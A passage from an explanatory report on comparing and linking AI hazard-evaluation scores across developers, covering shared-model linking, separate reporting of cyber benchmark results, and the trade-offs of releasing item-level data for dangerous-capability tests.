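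Screening is more practical when comparing only two models, because repeated attempts by those models can replace attempts by distinct models. About 78 attempts per model on each anchor give the same precision, or about 3,100 runs for 20 anchors. That many runs is affordable for multiple-choice questions but expensive for tasks that take hours. Screening can also make a link worse if most of the anchors have shifted in the same direction.

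Linking through shared models suits secret tests because developers do not have to show each other their items. Each developer runs the same models on its own test and publishes the scores, or an outside body such as CAISI does this for both tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index already uses benchmark scores to combine about 40 benchmarks into one scale. Nguyen and Fithian note that, unlike time horizons, the index has no direct human interpretation.

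Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in the scales' units would take 23 to 31 shared systems. Open-weight models are the easiest to share, but they are usually less capable than the leading closed ones and may have weaknesses that the most dangerous models don't.

Reporting results separately, without a common scale, is the best option when tests have little in common, or when each developer only needs to know whether its own model has reached its own threshold. In an earlier evaluation, of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI listed scores test by test. Two of the models scored 65.6% and 66.7% on CVE-Bench, a hacking test, but 73.5% and 46.9% on another, Cybench. A single cyber score would have hidden that difference. (Cybench has only 40 tasks, so some of the gap may be noise.)

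Reporting each test's results separately requires only scores, margins of error, refusal rates and a description of the set-up. Regulators cannot use separate results to determine which developer's model is more dangerous, and many readers will compare the raw percentages anyway. But separate reporting is the most defensible choice when the two tests have ten or fewer tasks in common, no model has taken both, and the decision depends on a gap of less than about one logit.

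### Releasing item-level data

Developers seldom publish item-by-item results for hazard tests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish them in a standard format, along with the items, the test conditions and the models' responses. To show this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. They name DIF analysis as one possible use.

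The paper also contains evidence that difficulty is fairly stable across developers on a general test. The researchers calculated pass rates for 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions from 122 models, then recalculated them leaving out one developer's models at a time. The new pass rates correlated with the originals at 0.9988 on average, and at 0.994 without OpenAI's 21 models.

As with the added models in *RIDE*, this comparison uses mostly the same models on both sides, so the correlation would have been about 0.98 even if OpenAI's pass rates had been unrelated to the other models'. If both groups' pass rates have the same spread, the observed figure implies a correlation of about 0.77 between OpenAI's pass rates and those of all the other models. The same calculation gives about 0.90 for Alibaba's 27 Qwen models. These correlations suggest that different developers' models largely agree on which questions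 are hard, but the relative difficulty of some questions could still shift enough between developers to disturb a link that relies on a few items.

This proposal is hardest to apply to hazard tests. Once an item is public, it can end up in a model's training data, and a question about pathogens or a working exploit may be dangerous in itself. The paper suggests withholding some items, restricting access to verified researchers, or releasing items after a delay. A delay helps against contamination if testers have stopped using the item before its release. It does much less to reduce the danger from an item that would help someone build a weapon, because the item may be just as dangerous a year later.

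Developers could avoid much of this conflict by publishing results without the items. A Rasch link needs only a table that lists, for each attempt, the item's code, the model, the outcome and whether the model refused. Two developers with items in common could use the same codes for them. Outside analysts could then estimate the link and identify anchors with unusual results.

Explaining those results would still require access to the items. A government body with that access could explain results for several developers at once, and might also write and run shared tests itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has launched a programme of independent evaluations on blind datasets.
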